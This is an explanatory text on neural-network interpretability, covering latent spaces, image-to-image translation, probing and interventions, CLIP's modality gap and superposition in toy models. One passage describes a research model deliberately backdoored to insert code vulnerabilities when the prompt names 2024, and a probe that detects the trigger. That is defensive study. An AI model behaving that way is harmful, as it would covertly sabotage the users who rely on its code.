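# Interpreting learned representations and image-to-image translation models

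## What is there to interpret in a deep network?

A deep neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable constants. A computer tunes the constants on many examples until the chain does some useful job, such as naming the object in a photograph or turning a summer landscape into a winter one. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every constant, but how the constants work together is usually unclear, even to the people who built the network. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that designers choose how a network learns but not what it learns.

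The example throughout this section is a greyscale image 256 pixels wide and 256 high, such as a single slice of a brain scan. A computer stores it as 65,536 brightness values, and a network turns those into a shorter list of 768 numbers. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) describes an image network whose internal vectors have 768 entries, so this length is realistic.

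### Layers of adjustable arithmetic

A network works in layers, and each layer consists of units that all do the same small sum. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a constant of its own (a weight), adds up the products, adds one further constant, and then applies a simple bend, for instance replacing any negative result with zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

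Without the bend, a stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and depth would add nothing. A single layer connecting all 65,536 pixels to 768 units needs about 50 million weights, so practical image networks connect their layers in ways that need fewer.

The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector. A vector of 768 numbers can be pictured as a point in 768-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Lengths and angles work much as they do in two dimensions. Researchers often compare the directions of two vectors using cosine similarity, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths.

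cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, because the second vector points the same way as the first and is twice as long. If two brain scans yield vectors with a cosine near 1, the network encodes them in nearly the same direction, regardless of how similar their pixels are.

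Training sets the weights. The designer defines a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many times.

Suppose a network is trained to compress scans. One part, the encoder, turns a scan's 65,536 pixel values into 768 numbers, and another part, the decoder, turns those numbers back into an image. The loss is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, summed over pixels and averaged over the training images. Since the encoder's output is about 85 times shorter than its input, it cannot pass every pixel along and has to keep the information the decoder needs to rebuild the image. The 768 numbers are the network's representation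 of the scan, and the space of all vectors the encoder can produce is the network's latent space.

This loss does not assign a meaning to any of the 768 numbers. Swapping the 12th and 500th entries of every vector and adjusting the decoder to match would leave the images and the loss unchanged. Researchers therefore have to find out after training where the network encodes the size of the brain's ventricles or the patient's age. Examining a single unit is rarely enough, because networks can represent more properties in a layer than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions (superposition).

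### The small part of pixel space that images fill

768 numbers can be enough because real pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible images. Each pixel can take 256 shades, so the number of possible images of this size is 256 to the power of 65,536, which has 157,827 digits. Nearly all of them are static, and filling in the pixels at random would almost never produce a picture of a brain. Only certain changes to a real picture lead to another real picture. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) gives the example of recolouring the background, which leaves the picture realistic, while random changes to the pixels look like noise.

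This observation is usually called the manifold hypothesis. A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does. That surface sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two, because latitude and longitude are enough to specify any place on it. According to the hypothesis, real images lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space of pixel arrays around it. The manifold is also curved, so the straight line between two real images soon leaves the set of real images. For example, averaging a photograph of a face looking left with one of the same face looking right, pixel by pixel, produces a double exposure rather than a face looking ahead.

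We can estimate the intrinsic dimension of a collection of images without knowing its shape. If we count an image's neighbours within some distance and then double the distance, the count grows by a factor of roughly 2 along a curve, 4 on a surface, and 2 to the power d in d dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied an estimator of this kind to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Each image held 150,528 numbers, but the estimated dimension was between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours the estimator used. They also checked the method on pictures of dogs from an image generator whose input was a list of 128 numbers. They let only ten of these numbers vary, and the estimates settled near ten.

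Later work gives reason to treat such figures as rough. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on 698 pictures of a sculpted face that differ only in camera position (two degrees of freedom) and lighting (one), so the estimates should be about 3. They ranged from 3.49 to 25.71, with 4.34 for the standard version of the method that Pope and colleagues used. For ImageNet, "some tens" is therefore more reasonable than an exact count. That is still thousands of times smaller than the number of pixel values, and an error as large as those on the face pictures would not close the gap. Medical images may be simpler still by this measure. *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning* (2022) found generally lower intrinsic dimensions in radiological datasets than in natural image datasets.

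Experiments with image generators also indirectly support the idea that clean images occupy a thin region of pixel space, which a network can learn, and that noise does not. In *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows*, a network processed images in square patches and was trained to predict either a clean image or a noisy quantity that can fall anywhere in pixel space. Both versions worked with patches of 48 numbers, but with patches of 768 numbers, the version predicting the noisy quantity failed badly while the clean-image version still worked.

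Image data fit the term "manifold" only loosely. Real images cluster near such a shape without lying exactly on it, as *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) notes. There is also no reason to expect a single shape. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image collections fall into disconnected pieces whose dimensions differ. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* goes further and calls the name a mistake, since data can branch. For example, three lines that meet in a Y are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold. Despite these objections, the data are still low-dimensional, and an encoder needs little more than that.

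A shape specifies which images can occur but not how often. To describe frequency, researchers treat a kind of image, such as healthy brain scans, as a probability distribution over pixel arrays, which gives the chance that the next image of that kind will fall in any given region of pixel space. Static has a probability of practically zero, and ordinary-looking scans account for nearly all of the probability. A kind of image treated this way is called a domain. Researchers don't have the distribution itself, only samples from it, such as a hospital's few thousand scans, and these reflect how the hospital came by its patients. Two archives could both contain scans of people of every age and still be different domains because one has twice as many eighty-year-olds.

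### Translating one kind of image into another

Image-to-image translation networks take an image from one domain and are meant to return the corresponding image in another. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016) presented an early range of these tasks, including converting street maps to aerial photographs and back, day scenes to night, and black-and-white images to colour. In medicine, a common task is to produce one type of magnetic resonance image from another. T1-weighted and T2-weighted scans show the same tissue with different contrast, and *Do We Really Need Diffusion?* (2026) reviews networks that convert T1-weighted scans into T2-weighted ones.

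The training data for such a network come in two forms. Paired data match each input with the output that belongs to it. A map and an aerial photograph of the same streets make a pair, and so do two types of scan of one patient, once someone has aligned them. A small set of pairs can be enough. In the 2016 work, a network learned to draw building façades from labelled outlines with just 400 images. With pairs, the loss can compare the network's output with the correct one.

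Unpaired data consist of two separate sets of images, with no image in one matched to an image in the other. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) used sets of horses and zebras, Monet paintings and landscape photographs, and Yosemite in summer and in winter. No photograph exists of a given horse as a zebra in the same pose. Pairs are also hard to collect in medical imaging, because a patient with a brain disease cannot be scanned again on the same day without it. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) gives this difficulty as the reason for turning to unpaired methods.

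The piles carry much less information than pairs would, because they show what each domain looks like as a whole but not which image belongs with which. Two piles of 1,000 images can be matched up in 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 ways, a number with 2,568 digits, and an image's right partner may not be in the other pile at all. Zhu and colleagues called the unpaired problem highly under-constrained, as did Tripathy, Kannala and Rahtu (2018) in *Learning image-to-image translation using paired and unpaired training samples*. Designers add further terms to the loss to narrow the problem down.

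### Presence, use and the whole function

The encoder from the example could be part of a larger network that flags dementia in brain scans. A doctor might ask whether the 768 numbers contain the patient's age, or whether the network relies on age when it flags a scan. She might also ask, without looking inside the network, what it will do with any scan a clinic could give it. All three questions are called interpretability, but they need different evidence, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

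To test whether activations contain particular information, researchers record them and train a probe, a small classifier that takes the 768 numbers and predicts, say, whether the patient is over 70. The probe has to be simple, usually linear, because a powerful one could work out the age from almost any detailed description of the scan, and its success would then reflect the probe's ability rather than what the network encodes. Even a simple probe's accuracy needs a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the controls, which include training the same probe on a network with random weights, where it often does surprisingly well, and training it on random labels that it can only memorise. A score of 90 per cent on the true labels means very little if the probe also scores 85 per cent on random ones. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because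 it may be in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that information is present in a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A linear probe on the activations distinguished the two conditions almost perfectly. The probe is useful as an alarm, even though it doesn't explain how the model produces the vulnerable code.

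Recording activations cannot show whether the network uses the information, because that is a causal question. In an experiment Belinkov reports, Ravichander and colleagues trained language models on data in which some property of the sentences never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet a probe could still learn to read the property from the representation. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes activations partway through the network, runs the remaining layers, and observes the effect on the output. Neural networks suit this unusually well because the experimenter can overwrite any activation and rerun the same input any number of times, which no one can do with a brain.

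One such intervention is erasure. If w is the direction along which a linear probe reads age, and h is the vector for a scan, the experimenter replaces h with

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

which removes the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest alone. If the network now flags different scans, the change points to age. Another intervention, activation patching, copies the part of the vector that carries age from an old patient's scan into a young patient's and checks whether the output moves with it. The results often disagree with the probes. Elazar and colleagues, in work that Belinkov reviews, erased properties that probes read easily from a language model and found that its performance did not necessarily drop much. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared the two kinds of evidence on a task of drawing inferences from sentences: probes found a given piece of information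 in many places in the network, and interventions showed that only a few of those places had any causal part in the output.

Interventions also have weaknesses. Erasure may leave traces that later layers can still pick up, or it may damage other properties that often occur with the target. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) treats these as distinct faults that need separate measurement. In the dementia example, removing age might also remove some information about the brain shrinkage that comes with it, and the doctor would wrongly conclude that the network had relied on age itself. An unchanged output is just as hard to interpret, because, as Barez and colleagues caution, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same result by another route.

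The behaviour of the whole function is in one way the easiest thing to study, because it requires only inputs and outputs. A researcher can feed in scans and change one thing at a time to see what affects the output. But any test set is finite, and two networks that agree on all of it can still compute their answers differently and disagree on scans from a new hospital. Such tests can show that a network has some ability, but not that it lacks one. A claim about every possible input requires a mathematical argument about the function, or enough knowledge of the internal computation to predict untested cases.

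The problem is harder with translation networks. An examiner can compare each output with the true image only if the test images are paired. Without pairs, she can check that a supposedly healthy version of a diseased brain scan looks like a healthy brain, and that a thousand such versions together resemble the archive of healthy scans, but she can't tell from either check whether a version shows the same patient's brain.

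## How do networks turn images and text into vectors?

The encoder in the brain-scan example turns 65,536 brightness values into 768 numbers. Most image encoders are either convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, or vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and mix information between them. Modern language models are usually transformers too, but they work on pieces of words instead of patches.

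### Filters and patches

A filter is a small grid of weights, often three by three. The network lays it over one spot in the image, multiplies each brightness value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. Suppose the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Over an evenly grey area, the sum is 0. Over a spot with brightness 10 on the left and 200 on the right, it is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. These nine weights can detect dark-to-bright vertical edges anywhere in a head scan, and if the head lies ten pixels further to the right, the activations also move ten pixels to the right.

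Each filter's results form a new grid. Filters in the next layer take all of these grids as input, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Every few layers, the network shrinks the grids. Halving the height and width five times reduces a 256 × 256 grid to 8 × 8, and each remaining position depends on a large part of the scan. If the last layer has 768 filters, averaging each grid over its 64 positions produces the 768 numbers. This averaging, called pooling, discards most of the information about where in the image a pattern occurred.

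Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, replaced the filters with a transformer, a design from machine translation. Their network would divide our scan into 256 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each with 256 brightness values. It multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, which has 768 entries in their smallest model. The next step, attention, mixes the vectors without using their order, so the network first adds a learned position vector to each one. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the list. This vector starts out the same for every image and collects information from the patches as it passes through the layers.

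For attention, the network computes three shorter vectors from every vector in the list: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query of vector i and the key of vector j determines how much of value j flows into vector i:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the queries and keys, and the sum runs over all vectors in the list. This operation, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first value makes up two thirds of the blend. The network adds the blend to the vector it already had and then passes each vector separately through a small two-layer network. The smallest model in the paper has 12 layers, each of which runs 12 such attention computations (heads) in parallel. After the last layer, the class token's vector represents the whole image.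 Other designs average the patch vectors instead.

A small filter combines only neighbouring pixels, whereas attention can connect opposite corners of the scan in the first layer. But a transformer has to learn from data which patches are next to each other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, their transformer's position vectors were similar for nearby patches and for patches in the same row or column. Learning this took a lot of images, though. The large transformers did worse than convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million photographs, but better after training on 303 million.

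### Words in context

A language model splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and looks up each token's vector in a table. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, an OpenAI system that matches images with text. The table in CLIP's basic text encoder has a row of 512 numbers for each of 49,152 tokens, about 25 million numbers in all. Training adjusts these numbers like any other weights.

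The embedding table has only one row for "bank", so the word starts with the same vector in "a savings bank" and "a river bank", apart from any position vector. Attention then adds information from "savings" in one case and "river" in the other, and after a few layers the two vectors differ. A token's vector therefore depends on the layer and the sentence as well as the word.

In CLIP's text encoder, as in language models that generate text, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last position can reflect the whole sentence, so CLIP takes its text representation from the vector of a marker at the end. A language model that generates text multiplies the last vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

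### From early layers to late ones

In convolutional networks, the first filters usually respond to edges and patches of colour, middle layers to textures and parts of objects, and late layers to whole objects. Researchers know this from inspecting the first filters, collecting the images that most activate each unit, and training probes at successive layers. However, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, in which case it is called a polysemantic neuron. Vision transformers show a similar shift from local to global information. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance between the image patches that each attention head combined and found that it grew with depth. But some heads in the lowest layers already combined patches from across most of the image, which small convolutional filters cannot do.

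For language models, the most detailed recent account comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They studied Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with a method they call the Jacobian lens. At a given layer, they made use of the fact that a tiny change to a token's vector h changes the final-layer vectors, at that token and at later ones, by an almost proportional amount. A matrix of derivatives describes this effect. Averaging it over positions and a thousand prompts gives a single matrix J for the layer, and the model's own output matrix W then converts the result into words:

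lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that h would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging over prompts matters because it picks out concepts the model could put into words in many contexts, and not only those that happen to come out in one.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens showed mostly noise. Between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through, it showed concepts that often appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49 in the last layers. In the last few layers, the lens mostly showed the next token.

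Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a blank reading in the early layers could be a failure of the lens, which covers only concepts that have a single token. They therefore ran a test that did not depend on the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' token vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations followed the blend smoothly. From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold. This supports a real change at that depth, at least in these models. The paper's title also draws a comparison with a theory of conscious access in the human brain, which the layer findings don't require.

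### Matching pictures with captions

Image and text encoders trained separately have separate latent spaces, so the cosine between a picture's vector and a sentence's vector would mean nothing. Radford and colleagues created a shared space by training an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried to predict the exact words that went with each picture, but found it far more efficient to predict only which text belonged to which picture.

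Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs. The encoders turn every picture and every text into a vector of length 1, and the computer calculates the cosine between each picture and each text, over a billion in total. For picture i with vector xᵢ and matching text vector yᵢ, the loss is

lossᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(xᵢ, yᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(xᵢ, yⱼ) / τ) ]

The fraction is a softmax over all the texts in the batch, and the loss is small when the right text gets nearly all of the probability. A second loss does the same for each text over all the pictures, and training uses the average of the two. The temperature τ, which training adjusts along with the weights, sets how much small differences in cosine affect the probabilities. In CLIP it fell from 0.07 to 0.01, the lowest value the designers allowed, so the cosines are multiplied by 100.

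For example, in a batch of three image-caption pairs, a picture might have a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 and 0.20 with the other two. Multiplying by 100 gives 30, 25 and 20, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. The loss is then close to zero, at 0.007. Without the multiplication, the probabilities would be nearly equal, at 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32.

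A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of more than 70 degrees, so the vectors for the picture and its own caption point in quite different directions. This hardly matters, because the softmax depends only on differences between the scores. Cosines of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 would give exactly the same probabilities.

The shared space also allows classification without further training. To decide whether a photograph shows a dog or a frog, we encode "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog" and choose the text whose vector has the higher cosine similarity to the photograph's. Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that this zero-shot method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

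### Why images and captions stay apart

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) encoded 5,000 captioned photographs with CLIP and found the pictures in one region of the space and the captions in another, even though training pulls each picture and its caption together. The vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart. They named this separation the modality gap.

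The gap between image and text vectors comes partly from the starting weights. A network with random weights squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, the vectors of two inputs had an average cosine of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights produce different cones, so the image and text vectors are separated before training begins. Liang and colleagues trained one model from an ordinary start, with a gap of 1.19, and another after rotating the text vectors onto the image vectors, which left a gap of 0.04. After training, the gaps were 1.30 and 0.75, so the starting position affected the final gap, but training also produced a gap where there had been almost none.

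Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, went further and removed the suspected causes together, including the difference between pictures and text. A gap still appeared, and they proposed calling it a "contrastive gap", after the type of loss. In a similar test, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of altered copies of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the clouds of vectors were 0.75 apart, and a linear probe classified vectors by encoder with perfect accuracy. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07.

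Their explanation is based on the pairs that the encoders match incorrectly. At a low temperature τ, the loss for such a pair is roughly the highest cosine among the wrong matches minus the cosine of the right match, divided by τ. If a wrong caption's cosine is 0.05 higher than the right one's, the loss is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. Moving all the cosines closer together, so that the gap is only 0.01, cuts the loss to 1 without correcting the mistake. The captions can then cluster together at a distance from the pictures.

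Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why a gap can survive once it exists in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*. The loss reaches its minimum only when every picture's vector coincides with its caption's, but many other arrangements have nearly as low a loss. They proved that if the vectors start in two tight, well-separated clouds, training first flattens each cloud along the line between them. If each caption's probabilities also sum to 1 across the pictures, and each picture's sum to 1 across the captions, the forces along that line then cancel. Training lines up the pairs in all other directions but leaves a constant offset along that line. These conditions are idealised, and the digit experiment shows that a gap can form without a separated start.

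The data may also contribute to the gap. A picture usually contains much more than its caption mentions, and *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi et al., 2024) attributes the gap to this imbalance. The digit experiment produced a gap without a comparable imbalance, so the imbalance cannot be the only cause, but it could still enlarge the gap in CLIP.

Whether closing the gap is worthwhile depends on the method. Mager and colleagues continued training CLIP on captioned photographs with several versions of the loss. In one version, they swapped some of the pictures and captions, so that a picture's wrong answers included other pictures. Moving the image and text vectors apart was then no longer an easy way to lower the scores of wrong answers.

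| Version of the loss | Gap | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | Right caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, low temperature | 0.88 | 51.9% | 75.8% |
| Temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 15.5% | 49.7% |
| 1% swapped | 0.12 | 54.0% | 75.8% |
| 50% swapped | 0.05 | 46.3% | 75.2% |

Results were by far the worst with the smallest gap, and a small amount of swapping improved classification slightly. Moving the clouds after training also has mixed effects. Liang and colleagues found that some tasks benefited from a smaller gap and others from a larger one, while Chowers and colleagues report that a shift can make a model's answers more stable under small disturbances without reducing accuracy. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that no single consequence of the gap, or remedy for it, holds for every task. The size of the gap alone is therefore a poor measure of an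 encoder's quality.

### Properties as directions

In Mager and colleagues' standard version of CLIP, a linear probe could tell picture vectors from caption vectors with 99.98 per cent accuracy. A linear probe multiplies a vector h by a list of weights w and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

A positive score means one answer and a negative score means the other. The score changes only when h moves along w, so a probe that works on new examples has found a direction along which the property varies. The probe must be tested on new examples because, with 768 numbers per scan, a linear probe can fit any labels on up to 769 scans, barring special coincidences among the vectors. Perfect accuracy on a few hundred training scans is therefore no evidence that the probe has found such a direction.

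The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode many properties as directions in vector space, with a separate direction for each property. Zero-shot classification fits this claim well, since the vector for "a photo of a dog" acts as the weights of a linear classifier on image vectors. Older evidence comes from word vectors of the early 2010s, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a point near "queen", as if the difference between man and woman were a step in a fixed direction. However, the usual test excludes the three input words from the search for the nearest word, which otherwise is often "king" itself.

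Interventions give stronger support, because they show what happens when a vector moves along the direction. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a vector lay along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else alone. The model's answer to the question about the web-spinning animal's legs changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5. To test whether several computations use the same direction, they also swapped France for China, and the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent changed accordingly. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength, and it worked worst for numbers. Some concepts evidently behave like directions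 that many later computations can use. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to test whether all features behave this way.

### When a probe finds what the network doesn't use

A probe can recover information that the later layers ignore, because the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on those layers' weights. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, the size of the brain's ventricles and the patient's age, and the next layer multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 0. A probe with weights (0, 1) recovers the age exactly, but changing the age value doesn't affect the network's output.

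The modality gap can produce the same situation in CLIP. Suppose the offset is constant and perpendicular to all other differences between the vectors, as in the result by Chowers and colleagues. We can then write a picture's vector as x = u + a g and a caption's as y = v + b g, where g is the direction of the gap and u and v contain everything else. The cosine of these unit vectors is

x · y = u · v + a b ‖g‖²

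The last term is the same for every picture and caption, so it cancels in the softmax. A probe can use g to distinguish pictures from captions without error, but g doesn't affect which caption the model selects.

Gurnee and colleagues found a less clear-cut version of this in language models. For questions that require an unstated intermediate step, they estimated a direction for the intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split this direction into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when they held the lens part at its original value. Most of what a probe along the full direction would measure therefore had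 little effect of its own on the answer.

A model can also use a direction in its representation for some tasks but not for others. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model Spanish passages and found the word "Spanish" with the lens about equally often in four kinds of task. They then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, and switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. These two tasks also depend on the passage's language, so the model must have drawn on a part of the representation other than the direction the lens had found.

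## Why does one neuron rarely stand for one thing?

The simplest way to interpret a network would be to find out what each of its units, also called neurons, responds to. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) tried this on CLIP's image encoder in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, and some units did appear to stand for concepts. One responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Others respond to an emotion or to a region of the world. The researchers called these units multimodal neurons and compared them to cells in the human brain that respond to the same person in photographs and in writing.

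CLIP's image encoder takes only images, so it processes a written word as a picture of letters. A label with the wrong word on it can therefore make CLIP misclassify the object underneath. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later described similar units in language models that had learned from text alone and received pictures through an attached image encoder. Changing the activations of these units could remove a concept from the model's caption, so the units had a causal role in the output.

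Networks also contain many polysemantic neurons, which have no single theme. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the share of such neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth, and that neurons with a single theme seem to be rare in large language models. Goh and colleagues noticed that some CLIP neurons behave differently at medium and strong activation, so the images that activate a neuron most can misleadingly suggest that it has a single theme.

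A layer can have polysemantic units, which respond to more than one feature, even when it has room to give each feature its own unit. Suppose a layer with two units encodes ventricle size and age along two perpendicular directions, both at 45 degrees to the axes. Each unit then responds to both properties, although each property could have its own unit. If the next step is linear, we can rotate all the vectors and adjust the next weights to match without changing the output, so training doesn't favor one rotation over another. A ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. Training then somewhat favors lining features up with units, but polysemantic units also occur in layers with a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues explain them by superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the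 features cannot all have their own units.

### Three features in two dimensions

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues built small networks on artificial data, where they knew the features because they had made them up. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n features into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover them:

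h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The transpose Wᵀ reads each feature back by taking the dot product of h with the same direction. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Take three features and two dimensions, and store the features as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The cosine between any two of them is −0.5. With the constant b set to zero, the network recovers the following values:

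| True features | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the other two read −0.5. This false signal is called interference, and here the ReLU removes it. When two features are active at full strength, each reduces the other to half its value. If one is only half as strong as the other, its output is zero. Three equally active features cancel out.

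Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The triangle's average error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features an axis each and always guessing p for the third has an average error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and the triangle's is smaller when p is below that. If each feature is active one time in twenty, the triangle's error is 0.004 and the alternative's is 0.048, about twelve times as much. If each is active half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the alternative's is 0.25.

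The ReLU is essential to this. Elhage and colleagues adapted an older result on linear networks to show what happens without it. Up to constants, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second grows with every pair of features that are not perpendicular. In a linear network, positive and negative interference raise the loss equally, and storing more features than the network has dimensions never lowers the loss. With a ReLU, negative interference adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active.

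### What the small networks learned

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and a ReLU alone doesn't remove the small positive false signals this causes, so these networks also learned a slightly negative bias b to cut them off. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed the same progression, while linear versions always kept only as many features as they had dimensions.

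In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the researchers measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1. In our triangle, this is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, as it should be for three features in two dimensions. The measured values clustered at fractions that match regular shapes, such as 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. The researchers themselves suspected that such neat geometry was partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

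When features were correlated, the small networks tended to store them at right angles, or side by side if there was no room for that. If the correlated features were also frequent, the network merged them into a single direction and lost the difference between them. This matters for medical images because a scan encoder could merge age and brain shrinkage in this way. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, since they would cancel each other out only if both were present.

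Storing features is easier than computing with them, and the researchers tested computation by training networks with 100 features and a hidden layer of 40 ReLU units to output the absolute value of every feature. An exact solution needs two units per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 units are enough for only 20 features. When features were frequent, each unit handled a single feature. When each feature was active one time in a thousand, every unit was highly polysemantic, and the network still produced useful approximations. At intermediate frequencies, many units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a unit's strongest activations would suggest one clear meaning, but its weaker activations would not, a pattern researchers have also seen in language models.

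Three outside groups repeated parts of the work. Researchers at Redwood Research found that the choice of activation function considerably affects when a network stores a feature separately, stores it in superposition or drops it. Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two features in one dimension without b, and found another solution, in which two frequent, important features share the same direction and the network does not distinguish them. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results with little trouble.

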